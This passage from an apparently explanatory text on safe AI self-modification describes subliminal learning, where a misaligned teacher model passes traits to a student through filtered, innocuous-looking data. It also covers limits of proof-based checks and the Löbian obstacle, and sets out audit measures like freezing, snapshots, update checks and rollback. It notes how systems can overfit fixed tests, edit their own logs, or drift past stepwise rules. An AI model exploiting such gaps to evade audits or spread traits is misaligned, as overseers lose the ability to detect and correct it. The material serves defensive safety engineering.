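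The same thing happened with a harmful trait. One model had become misaligned after training on insecure code. A second model, trained on numbers the first had written, gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Other models that read the data couldn't reliably detect the trait. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so the signal is probably not a hidden meaning that any reader could find.

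For small changes, the reason is short enough to derive. Call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let g be the gradient of the student's output on some input. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ. If the student takes one training step towards the teacher's output, with learning rate η, its weights change by:

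2η(g·Δ)g

The dot product of this change with Δ is 2η(g·Δ)², which is never negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

Suppose, for example, that the student is the original six-weight network and the teacher differs only in the first neuron's output weight, which is 1.6 instead of 1.5. On (0, 1), the teacher outputs 1.6 and the student 1.5. One training step at a learning rate of 0.02 raises two of the student's weights slightly. On (4, 1), which wasn't in the training data, the student's output then rises from 6.5 to 6.52, closer to the teacher's 6.8.

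A filter that looks only at content would pass all of this data, so an auditor also needs to know which model wrote it and whether that model shares the student's starting weights. When a system trains on its own output, the two nearly always share starting weights. The experiments used simple traits, and the derivation covers only small differences between teacher and student, so some traits may not spread this way.

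### What can anyone prove about the next version?

Tests can miss so much that a proof of the next version's safety would be attractive, but there is a limit to what can be decided about programs in general. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "delete". For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "delete". Q would print the word only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves similarly that, in general, no procedure can decide whether a self-modification is an improvement.

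Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a finite network with inputs of limited length, because such a network always finishes and a checker could in principle try every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 8,000 tokens, far too many to try in practice. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case the theorem covers. Even then, the theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker can still return "don't know" for some programs, and engineers can restrict a system to the kinds of update they can verify.

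Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, uses that sort of restriction. It starts with a goal and axioms describing its hardware, its surroundings and its own code. Part of it searches for proofs, and it may rewrite any of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that making the change now will serve the goal better than continuing to look for a better change. Because the proof must show that the change is better than waiting, an approved change is the best choice available, given the axioms.

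That last condition is the weak point, because the proof guarantees nothing useful if the axioms misdescribe the world or the goal is wrong. A proof about a large neural network in an unpredictable environment may also be too long to find, in which case the machine never changes. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must pass over improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that the systems built since then, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, accept changes based on test results instead. This lets the systems make progress without a proof, but it has all the weaknesses of testing.

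Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described a further difficulty in 2013, the Löbian obstacle. It concerns a system that wants to build a successor that reasons as it does:

1. The maker acts only if it can prove, in a formal theory T, that the action is safe. The successor will follow the same rule with the same theory.
2. The maker therefore knows that, if the successor takes an action, T proves the action safe.
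3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the maker has to prove in T that whatever T proves safe is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S.

The maker can't approve the successor on general grounds, so it would have to prove in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe. That defeats the purpose of building a successor to handle new situations. If the theory T contained a general statement of trust in its own proofs, T could prove anything, including that dangerous actions are safe. The maker can trust a successor that uses a weaker theory, but then each generation has a weaker theory than the last.

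One way around the obstacle is for the maker to stay in place and check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, since checking a particular proof requires no general trust. This takes time and works only if the maker can follow the proofs. Another is to replace certainty with probability. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements under which a reasoner comes to trust its own future judgements. No system in use today waits for a proof before it changes itself, so the obstacle is a problem for one ideal of safe self-modification. The more immediate risk when a model approves its own successor is that both make the same mistakes.

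### Freezing, snapshots, checks and rollback

Without proofs, engineers have to limit how far the system can get ahead of what they know about it.

| Measure | What it makes possible | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freezing | The audit describes the system in use | The system stops learning |
| Snapshots | Investigators can rerun the version that failed | Storage |
| Checking each update | A bad update never goes into use | Time, and many tests |
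| Rollback | The system returns to an earlier version | Everything good it has learned since |

Freezing the system during an audit solves the timing problem, but it slows updates. If the system that updates daily must pass a ten-day audit before each change, it makes one update in the time it would have made ten. A company could instead keep the audited version in service while a separate copy keeps learning, but users would then get a system at least ten days behind that copy. Freezing the weights isn't enough if the agent can still change its memory, tools or instructions, as the coding agent's falling refusal rate shows.

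A trillion weights take up two terabytes, so a year of daily snapshots needs 730 terabytes. If each update is a low-rank adapter, saving only the adapters takes under 1% of that. For a model that updates every thousand tokens, engineers could save the text and an occasional full copy, then recreate the versions in between. Rounding differences can make the recreated weights differ from the originals, so engineers should test this method before relying on it. A useful snapshot also includes the code, prompts and memory.

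Checking every update becomes impractical when updates are frequent. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. That is manageable for one update a day, but 864,000 updates in ten days would take 2.6 billion trials, so a system that fast would need checks on batches of updates. Each check should compare the new version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. If a rule lets each update lower the refusal rate by half a percentage point, a hundred updates can lower it by 50 points without breaking the rule. Some of the tests should be new each time, because a system that keeps whatever changes pass will gradually fit itself to fixed tests. The tests and logs must also be stored where the system can't edit them.

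Rollback depends on the other measures because someone has to notice the fault and have a good version to return to. With 365 daily snapshots, an investigator can find the first faulty version in about nine tests by repeatedly halving the range, as in the search for a working circuit. This also identifies the update responsible, which a tool such as the Imprint Reader might be able to describe. The search works only if the fault persists once it appears and the test detects it reliably.

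Restoring an old version doesn't reverse what the faulty one did in the meantime, such as sending emails or making payments. Text that the faulty version wrote may also already be in the training data of other models. Engineers can't assume this text is harmless because it looks harmless, since a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when the text seems unrelated to them (subliminal learning). A full rollback therefore means tracing which models trained on the text and rolling those back too.
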